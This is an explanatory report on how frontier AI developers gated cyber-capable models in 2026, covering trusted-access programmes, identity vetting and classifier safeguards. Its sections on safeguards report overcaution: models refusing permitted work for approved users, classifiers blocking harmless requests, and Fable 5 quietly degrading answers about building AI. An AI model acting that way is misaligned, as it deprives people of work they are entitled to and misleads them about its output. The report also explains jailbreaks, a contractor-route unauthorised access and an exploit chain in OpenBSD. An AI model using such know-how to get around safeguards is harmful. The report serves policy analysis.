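# How frontier AI developers compete on early access, bundled monitoring and controlled release

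## Why developers began to hold back parts of their strongest models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google (which makes Gemini) are among the main companies that build them. Until 2026, these companies usually released a new model to anyone who registered or paid, without vetting each user, which is known as general availability. During 2026, they began to give selected organisations early access, which means use of a model, or of a capability in it, before or instead of general availability. They also began to block some abilities for everyone else and to monitor customers' use more closely. They did this mainly because the models had become very good at breaking into computer systems, though they also worried about biology.

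### What a frontier developer sells

Frontier developers mostly sell the use of their models. A model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, which stay on machines the developer owns or rents. A customer sends a request over the internet, and the model runs on those machines and returns an answer. Customers pay by the amount of text. At its launch in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

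Every request passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can refuse it. Fable 5 came with safeguard classifiers, smaller systems that detect and block dangerous requests or outputs. Anthropic said at the launch that when a classifier catches a request, a weaker model answers in place of Fable 5. The developer can also keep records. Anthropic requires all traffic on models of this strength to be kept for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. Finally, the developer can restrict use to named customers. *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes how AWS offered an earlier Anthropic model through Amazon's cloud to an "allow-list" of organisations.

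A developer can also withdraw a model altogether. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company went further than the order required because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

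None of this is possible with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Open weights let researchers study the model's internals and let companies use it without sending their data to anyone. But the developer cannot see requests or cut off access, and a user with some skill can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. The arrangements of 2026 therefore concern hosted models almost entirely.

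Hosting a model does not give its developer full control either. Users can sometimes get a model to do what its safeguards should block through ordinary requests (a "jailbreak"), and Anthropic thinks jailbreaks are probably impossible to rule out. A competitor can also collect a hosted model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them ("distillation"), which Anthropic says others have attempted on a large scale. OpenAI noted in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that the developer may see less of who is asking and why when customers use a model through another company's platform.

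### One flaw, two uses

A developer that can refuse requests still has to decide which ones to refuse. This is hard because many of the abilities in question are dual-use, meaning that the same ability serves protection and attack. For example, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs many firewalls.

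Computers number the bytes they send over the internet so that the receiver can confirm what has arrived. An option that OpenBSD added in 1998 lets the receiver confirm later data while earlier data is still missing, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. Its code checked that the end of each confirmed stretch fell within the expected range, but it did not check the start. An attacker could therefore send a start number about two billion (2^31) away from any real one. OpenBSD compares two numbers by subtracting them, and at that distance the subtraction overflowed, so the attacker's number counted as both before the gap and after all the data confirmed so far. OpenBSD then deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted entry, and crashed.

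A maintainer who wants to repair OpenBSD and an attacker who wants to crash a company's firewalls from another country both need to know this same chain of steps. Their requests would look the same too, since the researchers' prompt amounted to one sentence asking the model to find a security vulnerability in the program. The whole search took about a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Anthropic could not have removed the dangerous part of the ability by omitting training in hacking, because it had not included any. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently, and say that the same progress makes the model better at patching.

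A developer that blocks every request of this kind blocks the maintainers as well as the attackers. Anthropic accepted some of this with Fable 5 by giving its classifiers a wide safety margin, which means they deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. The alternative is to consider the user as well as the request. OpenAI argues that risk "isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user and their level of access. This reasoning led to the trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked for others.

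### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had held a model back once before. GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019, predicted the next word of a text and could write coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications", kept the trained model to itself and published a much smaller one. It released larger versions over the year, leaving time between them to study risks and benefits. This was an early staged release in which each stage was a larger version of the model, whereas in 2026 the term usually means opening one model to successive groups of users, with checks between the stages. OpenAI released the largest version, including its weights, on 5 November 2019 and hoped the process would be a test case for developers of future powerful models.

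The staged release was not a very informative test. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article written shortly before the last stage, OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions then available and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language modelling, had replicated it by August. The delay therefore held off determined imitators for about half a year, and nothing in that time showed whether the danger was real.

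### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to make generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company offered the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it only for defence. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

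A model that finds flaws is more dangerous if it can also write exploits, which are working attacks that use those flaws. Earlier models were poor at this. Carlini and colleagues had asked Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to write exploits for flaws it had found in Firefox, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete attack by morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the company was most concerned by the model's ability both to turn flaws into the components of an attack and to join those components into a complete one.

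Withholding the model from general release and giving it to software maintainers first was also meant to create a head start, a period in which defenders have a capability that attackers cannot yet get. Carlini and colleagues compare the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared that they would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard tool of defence, and the researchers expect language models to eventually become one too. General release before then carried a risk. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found, and if the model had been generally available, anyone could have used it to look for the rest. Anthropic expected the head start to be short, since other developers would soon reach the same level.

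Anthropic also did not yet have safeguards it trusted to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to try new ones on a less risky model first, so that it could eventually offer models of this strength to all its customers.

No rule forced Anthropic to withhold the model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches set levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, that the policy had not required it to withhold the model. In the same document, it rated catastrophic risks from the model as low. The company based the decision on its own judgement about cyberattacks, and it could decide differently next time.

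Some observers suspected marketing. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likens the launch to that of GPT-2 and says it has "elements of a publicity stunt", though it allows that the caution may be justified. The article argues that a company whose model is ahead of its rivals' loses little by stirring up interest while it prepares a commercial version. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi thinks the comparison with GPT-2 fails because OpenAI in 2019 was guarding against harms it could not specify, whereas Mythos Preview would have given attackers previously unknown exploits for nearly all the world's software.

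The second view has more evidence behind it, although "nearly all" is an overstatement. The flaws in OpenBSD, the video software FFmpeg and Linux were real, and their maintainers have fixed them. In April, the public mostly had to take Anthropic's word for the thousands of others. Outside contractors hired by the company had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. That is reassuring about those reports, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining flaws an attacker could use. The evidence is also compatible with a commercial motive, which would explain the publicity without making the exploits less usable.

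### What followed

Other developers soon adopted parts of the same approach. Google DeepMind (2026) confined a security model to governments and trusted partners, also in the name of a "head start" for defenders, and Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* introduced a programme for a similar circle with a newer model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) combined a statement of belief in broad access with a launch to a small group. The main events of 2026 after the Mythos Preview announcement were these:

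| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April | OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, for vetted users |
| 9 June | Anthropic makes Claude Fable 5 generally available and gives Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to vetted partners |
| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all customers |
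| 26 June | OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls; Anthropic restores Fable 5 the next day |
| 9 July | OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 generally available |
| 21 July | Google DeepMind announces Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners |
| By 2 September | Google launches its Fairwind Program with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
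| 3 September | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, first for organisations in its Daybreak access programme |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations |
| By late November | Anthropic has announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a privacy-preserving monitoring system, but customers cannot use it yet; OpenAI's counterpart is Private Safety Processing |

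Developers now compete on matters such as access, as well as on capability and price. Within a week of the Mythos Preview announcement, they were divided over who should get access. OpenAI said it would extend its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, provided they verified their identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* compared this with the roughly 40 organisations that had access to Anthropic's model, and quoted the OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin: "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". The difference was smaller than Matin implied, because OpenAI at first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

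Developers also compete on how little their monitoring burdens customers. Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), a promise that the developer will not store prompts and responses after processing a request. Anthropic's 30-day rule conflicts with that promise, and the company conceded in June that the rule "carries real costs for us with customers". OpenAI warned that ZDR users might face limits on its more permissive models. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is an attempt to resolve this conflict. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it runs the automated checks on data that stays in the customer's infrastructure.

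Safeguards also block harmless requests. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both harmful and harmless requests. The classifier it added to get the model back on sale in July blocks harmless coding requests more often.

Having to wait for a model is a disadvantage too, but the waits have been short. Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling a public model of the same class in less than three months (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to general availability in thirteen days, based on the dates in Polinder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna* (2026). OpenAI promised paying users access to GPT-6 Astra "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), although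 it had earlier slowed the release to add safety testing.

A developer that wants to release early has to convince customers and governments that its safeguards work, so developers now also compete on how credible their safety evidence is. Customers learned of two test results for Fable 5 from Anthropic, the company selling it. Anthropic reported that outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test.

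## Who gets early access and how they are vetted

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had a trusted access programme for security work, and Anthropic and OpenAI also had programmes for biology. Anthropic's and OpenAI's security programmes have become more alike since the companies disagreed over access in April, and Anthropic's is now more open in one respect.

### From invitations to applications

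Anthropic filled Project Glasswing mostly by invitation. It promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. Once the credits were used up, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the launch price of Fable 5. In June the company added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Organisations had spent the two months before the expansion lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

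Security professionals outside Glasswing could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but at first it relaxed safeguards only on Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October Anthropic extended it to Mythos models and split it into three tiers. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds the development of attack tools and penetration testing, which means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks. Glasswing's members are moving into Specialized Access and do not need new approval for current models.

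Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program. IntuitionLabs described it as invitation-only in September, but Anthropic now lets researchers apply. Approval for security work does not relax the biology safeguards.

OpenAI began by taking applications. It launched its programme in February with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), two months before Glasswing. Individuals who passed an automated identity check got fewer refusals on security tasks, and a limited set of organisations got more permissive models. OpenAI added further tiers in April and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest. In May, it offered three levels of access under GPT-5.5: the ordinary model, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and a separate model called GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work.

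In August OpenAI reorganised the upper two levels as Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Daybreak is the company's range of security products, and Trusted Access is now the part that determines who gets models that refuse fewer requests. Blue covers general-purpose models, and Red adds models trained for security research. OpenAI released the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, and it requires separate approval in addition to Red. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that it would go to a small number of customers at first.

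Google entered later. In *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Popa and Flynn (2026) announced that partners would get the model only through CodeMender, Google's system for finding and repairing flaws in code. CodeMender calls the model several times on the same code and combines the results in one report. In September Google replaced this pilot with the Fairwind Program, which offers CodeMender with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. Google counted more than 650 partners at launch.

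### Who may apply

Individuals can generally get only the lower tier of access at Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters can apply only for Defense Access, and they need a paid plan. OpenAI accepts individuals aged 18 or over for Daybreak Blue and reserves Daybreak Red for businesses, with a few individual exceptions. Google runs background checks on organisations, and applicants go through their Google Cloud account team. It has prioritised governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology.

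Organisations can fail vetting for reasons unrelated to their competence. Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in, including the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, according to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those customers might put the capabilities to other uses. OpenAI seems less reluctant, since its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) includes defence and law enforcement organisations among Daybreak's existing users.

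Access also depends on location, though neither company gives applicants a simple list of countries. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, where OpenAI tells people that it cannot approve them under its current identity and eligibility rules. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access with the US government.

### Proof of identity and purpose

Vetting for individuals is mainly an identity check. Anthropic asks for a physical passport, driving licence or similar document, and may also ask for a live selfie. The applicant describes their security work and accepts the terms. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, so the review is unlikely to be very thorough.

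Before an individual can start OpenAI's identity check, they need a paid plan, a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security and a physical security key, which is a small device holding a secret that nobody can copy off it. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. OpenAI also checks the signed information about the key's model, and it currently rejects two models from one manufacturer.

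Organisations face a business check. Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number. According to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI sends applicants through Persona, an outside identity-checking company, and then reviews their suitability itself. Signing a contract or buying a product does not guarantee approval. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on an organisation's security history and its "record of ethical operations".

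Anthropic's Red Team Access has the most detailed published requirements. A company's own red team, the employees who attack its systems to test them, must show that the company has a serious security programme. The team can do this with a current certificate under a recognised security standard or a paid reward scheme for reported flaws that has run for at least a year. The company must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

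A penetration testing firm can qualify with a single proof, such as a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and some evidence of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It aims to complete these reviews in two weeks, but they were taking longer in early December because of high demand.

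Vetting relies partly on what organisations say about themselves. Applicants for Red Team Access attest that they run background checks on staff, control the devices people use and restrict outgoing network traffic. Anthropic can enforce some other rules in software, such as limits on the number of users and the kind of login, but background checks are harder to verify from outside.

Vetting in biology relies more on institutions. OpenAI requires applicants to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply on behalf of their organisation, and a research purpose that fits its mission. An independent researcher would probably struggle to meet that last condition.

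### What approval unlocks

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three access levels with an example. A user asks for a working attack on a publicly known flaw in a widely used web technology. With ordinary access, the system either blocks the conversation or declines and offers something safer, such as a program that checks whether a system has the flaw. For a verified defender, the same model writes the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. If the user then asks for a test against a live server, the model declines at the verified level and suggests ways to check the user's own systems. At the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack for the live target and tries it on the practice server.

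The second request included no evidence that the user owned the live server or had permission to test it. OpenAI was relying on what it already knew about the user and on the terms the user had accepted. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so at this stage the top level of access mostly gave users broader permissions. That changed in August with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI also trained to find unknown flaws and combine them into complete attacks.

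The middle level, Daybreak Blue, gives less than its description might suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue removed the automated screening around the model, but not the refusals the model had learned in training. The test measured how often a model would respond, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have worked, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* describes the figures as success rates. The test also covered only the riskiest work, and Blue may help much more with the everyday tasks it is meant for.

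Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from frontier models. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was meant to solve this for the most trusted users, completed only 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test.

The newest models have partly reversed the two companies' positions. At the end of November, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but users needed Red for the same on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals cannot normally apply for Red, so a verified independent researcher gets the same safeguards on OpenAI's strongest general model as everybody else. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 in all three of its tiers. The same researcher can apply for Defense Access on an ordinary Pro plan and, if approved, use that model with relaxed safeguards, though they must buy usage credits. Developing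 exploits still requires Red Team Access, and Anthropic warns that the model may refuse permitted work even for approved users.

### Conditions of use

All three companies limit access mainly to an organisation's internal security work. OpenAI's users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. Google's partners may give access only to their internal security, incident response and penetration testing teams, and must track how employees use the model. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users per organisation and Specialized Access at 25. Anthropic bans some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

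A security company that wants to use the model for its clients needs separate permission. Anthropic's rules depend on who controls the model. It accepts applications for managed services, where the company's own staff operate the model and clients receive only reports or repaired code that the staff have reviewed. It also accepts some defensive products in which customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts. OpenAI forbids approved users from passing Daybreak on to customers but has a partner programme for that purpose. The programme began with 16 security providers, including IBM, CrowdStrike and Cisco.

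These rules help explain the appeal of a managed tool such as CodeMender. Someone who submits code and receives a list of flaws and repairs has fewer chances to misuse the model than someone who can ask it anything. Anthropic has a similar product, Claude Security, which scans code. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, customers on its Enterprise plans could run those scans on Mythos 5 from August. But a managed tool is less useful to a specialist whose work doesn't fit its procedure.

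Account security is also a condition. Anthropic currently lets Defense Access users log in with API keys, the long codes that let a program use the model, if the keys expire within seven days. From 15 December it will ban API keys for these users and require a login method that resists phishing, the use of fake websites to collect passwords. Red Team and Specialized users already have to switch API keys off. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI by default accepts API requests only from network addresses that the customer has registered. Anthropic also makes data retention a condition of its programme but exempts some customers.

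### How access ends

An approved user can lose access without doing anything malicious. OpenAI can withdraw an individual's approval if they turn off Advanced Account Security or no longer have a suitable key on their account. Someone who restores these settings must still verify their identity again, and OpenAI may refuse. At Anthropic, an organisation that exceeds its user limit on the developer platform loses access in all its workspaces until it removes the extra people. Serving customers without permission is also grounds for removal.

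Both companies keep a lot of discretion. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it, so a person who is wrongly rejected may never learn why.

OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked users to apply again. The company apologised for the disruption but did not explain in its notice what had gone wrong. The request to reapply suggests that at least some of the original checks were unsound.

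The table compares the security programmes around the start of December and includes Glasswing's original terms for reference. Prices are in dollars per million input and output tokens.

| | Project Glasswing (original terms) | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red | Google's Fairwind Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Mostly invited organisations; open-source maintainers could apply | Individuals for Defense Access; organisations for all tiers | Individuals for Blue; organisations for both | Organisations, with governments and critical infrastructure first |
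| What is checked | Importance of the partner's software; security requirements | Identity or business registration; security work; evidence of skill for the higher tiers | Identity and security key, or business check; suitability | Security history and ethical record |
| Model unlocked | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Blue: fewer refusals on some general models. Red: GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
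| Price | $25 / $125 after credits | Mythos 5.2: $8 / $40 | GPT-5.6 Cyber: $12.50 / $75 | None listed |
| Countries | More than 15 in the June group | Case by case; US government takes part in top-tier reviews | Some regions excluded | Partners worldwide |
| Only in the developer's own tool? | No, also through cloud providers | No, also through cloud providers, with limits on Amazon Bedrock | No, also through Amazon Bedrock | Offered with CodeMender |

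Price has become less of an obstacle at Anthropic, where Mythos 5.2 costs less than a third of what Mythos Preview did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists the price of the company's specialised model, and OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) reports that the model is available through Amazon's cloud.

### Few partners or many verified users

Anthropic gave its lack of strong enough safeguards as one reason for starting with a small group, and said in June that, to its knowledge, no other developer had them either. A small group is easier to vet and supervise. If its members are well chosen, it can also protect many other people, because a fix to a widely used operating system reaches everyone who installs the update. Google gives a similar reason for putting makers of core technology near the front of its queue.

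This argument works best for shared software. A hospital or water company also has its own old systems and settings, and fixing Linux doesn't correct mistakes in those. Anthropic accepted this point in the same June announcement, estimating that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It presented narrow access as temporary while it worked on safeguards.

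OpenAI argues that waiting is itself dangerous. It expects attackers to use AI at a speed and scale that defenders have not faced before, and wants trusted defenders "everywhere" to have strong models first. The company acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks, including misuse, but thinks the benefit to defenders outweighs them. However, every additional account is another that someone could steal or abuse, and a company that approves thousands of people has to automate much of the checking. One error can then affect many accounts at once, as OpenAI's verification fault shows.

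Which side is right depends a good deal on how soon attackers can get comparable models elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have them within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. If so, denying a small utility early access protects the public for less than a year, and the utility loses time it needed to prepare. But an early leak to a capable criminal group could do serious damage during that year. Neither company has published an estimate weighing these two harms, and one would be difficult to make.

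In practice, both developers use tiered access. They give many people help with defensive work and limit the tools for attack to a smaller group. This is a reasonable compromise, although the line between the two kinds of work is blurry, because defenders often need to see an attack succeed to know whether a flaw is serious.

Large firms have done well under both approaches. Besides the big technology companies, Glasswing's launch partners included JPMorganChase and several of the largest security firms. OpenAI named US Bank and the security company Zscaler among the participants in its programme. Axios called the two developers "kingmakers" because a security company with access to the best models has an advantage over one without. Broad access doesn't remove this advantage, because the higher tiers exclude individuals, established companies can produce certificates more easily than new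 ones, and small organisations may have to buy access to the strongest models through a security vendor that OpenAI or Anthropic has approved.

The developers have responded mainly with subsidies. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, with priority for water and electricity operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It wanted them to use it within six months. By then about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and later announced $35 million in credits. Much of this support consists of the companies' own products, so it also brings them users who may pay later. The subsidies lower the cost for small defenders, but a water company with one IT employee may lack the staff to act on the results. OpenAI recognised this problem and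 included training in its offer.

The complaint is therefore stronger for the higher tiers than for the lower ones. An individual maintainer can now get a frontier model with relaxed safeguards for defence, but a new security company that wants to compete with CrowdStrike still needs a developer's permission to offer the same capabilities to its customers.

### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

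Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group, but unauthorized users gained access on 7 April, the day it was announced, according to a Bloomberg account relayed on 21 April in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The users were a handful of people in a private online forum, and they had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg had documents and a source familiar with the matter, and the forum members gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

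The group was a private Discord channel that gathered information about unreleased AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an outside contractor, which helped the group get in. According to The Next Web, the group apparently guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic used for its other models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had obtained the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

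The known harm was small, though the claim that the group avoided security work comes from a source describing the group's own behaviour. How the group got access matters more. Anthropic had been very selective about its partners, but these users came in through a supplier without applying, so they never faced its checks. Even a narrow programme depends on the staff and contractors of every organisation involved, so one with 50 partners can depend on thousands of people.

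Vetting establishes an applicant's identity and stated purpose at the time they apply. It cannot detect a thief who later logs in with a customer's credentials, an approved employee who lends an account to a friend, or a qualified tester who attacks a system without permission. The evidence that Anthropic requests for Red Team Access would be just as genuine from that tester as from one who always had permission.

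The newer account rules deal with some of this. Requiring a physical key makes it much harder to steal a login from a distance, and making API keys expire limits how long a stolen one is useful. OpenAI's list of permitted network addresses would stop most outsiders from using a stolen key for GPT-6 Cyber, unless they had also broken into the customer's network. Rules like these might have blocked the Discord group, depending on how much of the contractor's access it was using. They don't stop an approved user from misusing the model, so the developer has to check what users ask it to do.

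## One model released with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two versions. Anyone can buy Claude Fable, where Anthropic checks requests more strictly. Vetted users can get Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone.

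Anthropic can remove the cyber and biology safeguards separately, so there are more than two sets of safeguards. At the launch in June, it gave security partners the model without the cyber safeguards. It planned to give selected biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but without those for biology and chemistry.

Using one model for all these customers is convenient because Anthropic can loosen or tighten Fable's safeguards by retraining a small classifier, which is much easier than training another frontier model. But Fable still has all the dangerous abilities of Mythos, so anyone who gets past the safeguards can use them. OpenAI has relied more on separate models, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber.

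### How Fable handles a dangerous request

If a Fable user asks for a program that breaks into a company's server, Fable may refuse because Anthropic trains its models to decline requests like this. Trained refusals are part of the model itself, so Mythos should have them too. This may be why Anthropic warns approved users that Mythos sometimes refuses permitted work.

Users can sometimes get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, so Anthropic also runs classifiers alongside Fable. They check both the request and the model's answer, since a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation.

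When a classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch. By August, Claude Opus 5 had replaced it for biology requests. Anthropic considers an answer from Opus far better for the user than a refusal, and Axios reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. When Anthropic tested the classifiers with this fallback switched off and no attempts at evasion, Fable made no progress on the hacking tasks.

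In the last step, Anthropic searches stored traffic for patterns of misuse. It wants any remaining universal jailbreaks to be so slow and costly that it can catch attackers this way before they use the jailbreaks at scale.

Fable 5 treated prompts about building cutting-edge AI differently, by degrading its answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, another DeepLearning.AI article, calls this controversial. If users aren't notified, a degraded answer is worse for them than a fallback, because they may mistake a deliberately poor answer for the model's best.

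### What the cyber classifiers should block

In July, Anthropic published a detailed list of what it wanted Fable 5's cyber classifiers to block. It sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trustworthy users |
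| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, responding to incidents | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Anthropic accepts that a penetration tester's work differs from a criminal's only in who does it and with whose permission, and a classifier that sees only the conversation can't verify either. Mythos is largely for users whose legitimate work such a classifier can't distinguish from a criminal's.

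The rule about finding flaws is harder to apply. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that other widely available models could also find, because it thinks knowing about them helps defenders more than attackers. It wants to block searches for flaws that only its own model could find. But a request to review code looks much the same in both cases, and nobody knows which flaws the code contains until the model has reviewed it. Which flaws fall into each group will also change as other developers' models improve.

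### The safety margin

Anthropic deals with this uncertainty through the safety margin, which it made much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose users send 10,000 requests about security, 100 of them harmful. A classifier gives each request a danger score between 0 and 1, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts.

| Blocking starts at (invented figures) | Harmful requests missed, out of 100 | Harmless requests blocked, out of 9,900 |
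|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1,980 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 396 more harmless ones, or about 26 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 0.2 stops only four more harmful requests and blocks another 1,485 harmless ones, or about 371 for each. At that setting, 95% of the blocked requests are harmless. Real classifiers will have different numbers, but this ratio tends to rise as the threshold falls because the harmful requests that are hardest to catch look most like harmless ones. Whether the strictest setting is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request could do.

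The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. If the margin is wide, a minor jailbreak may unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

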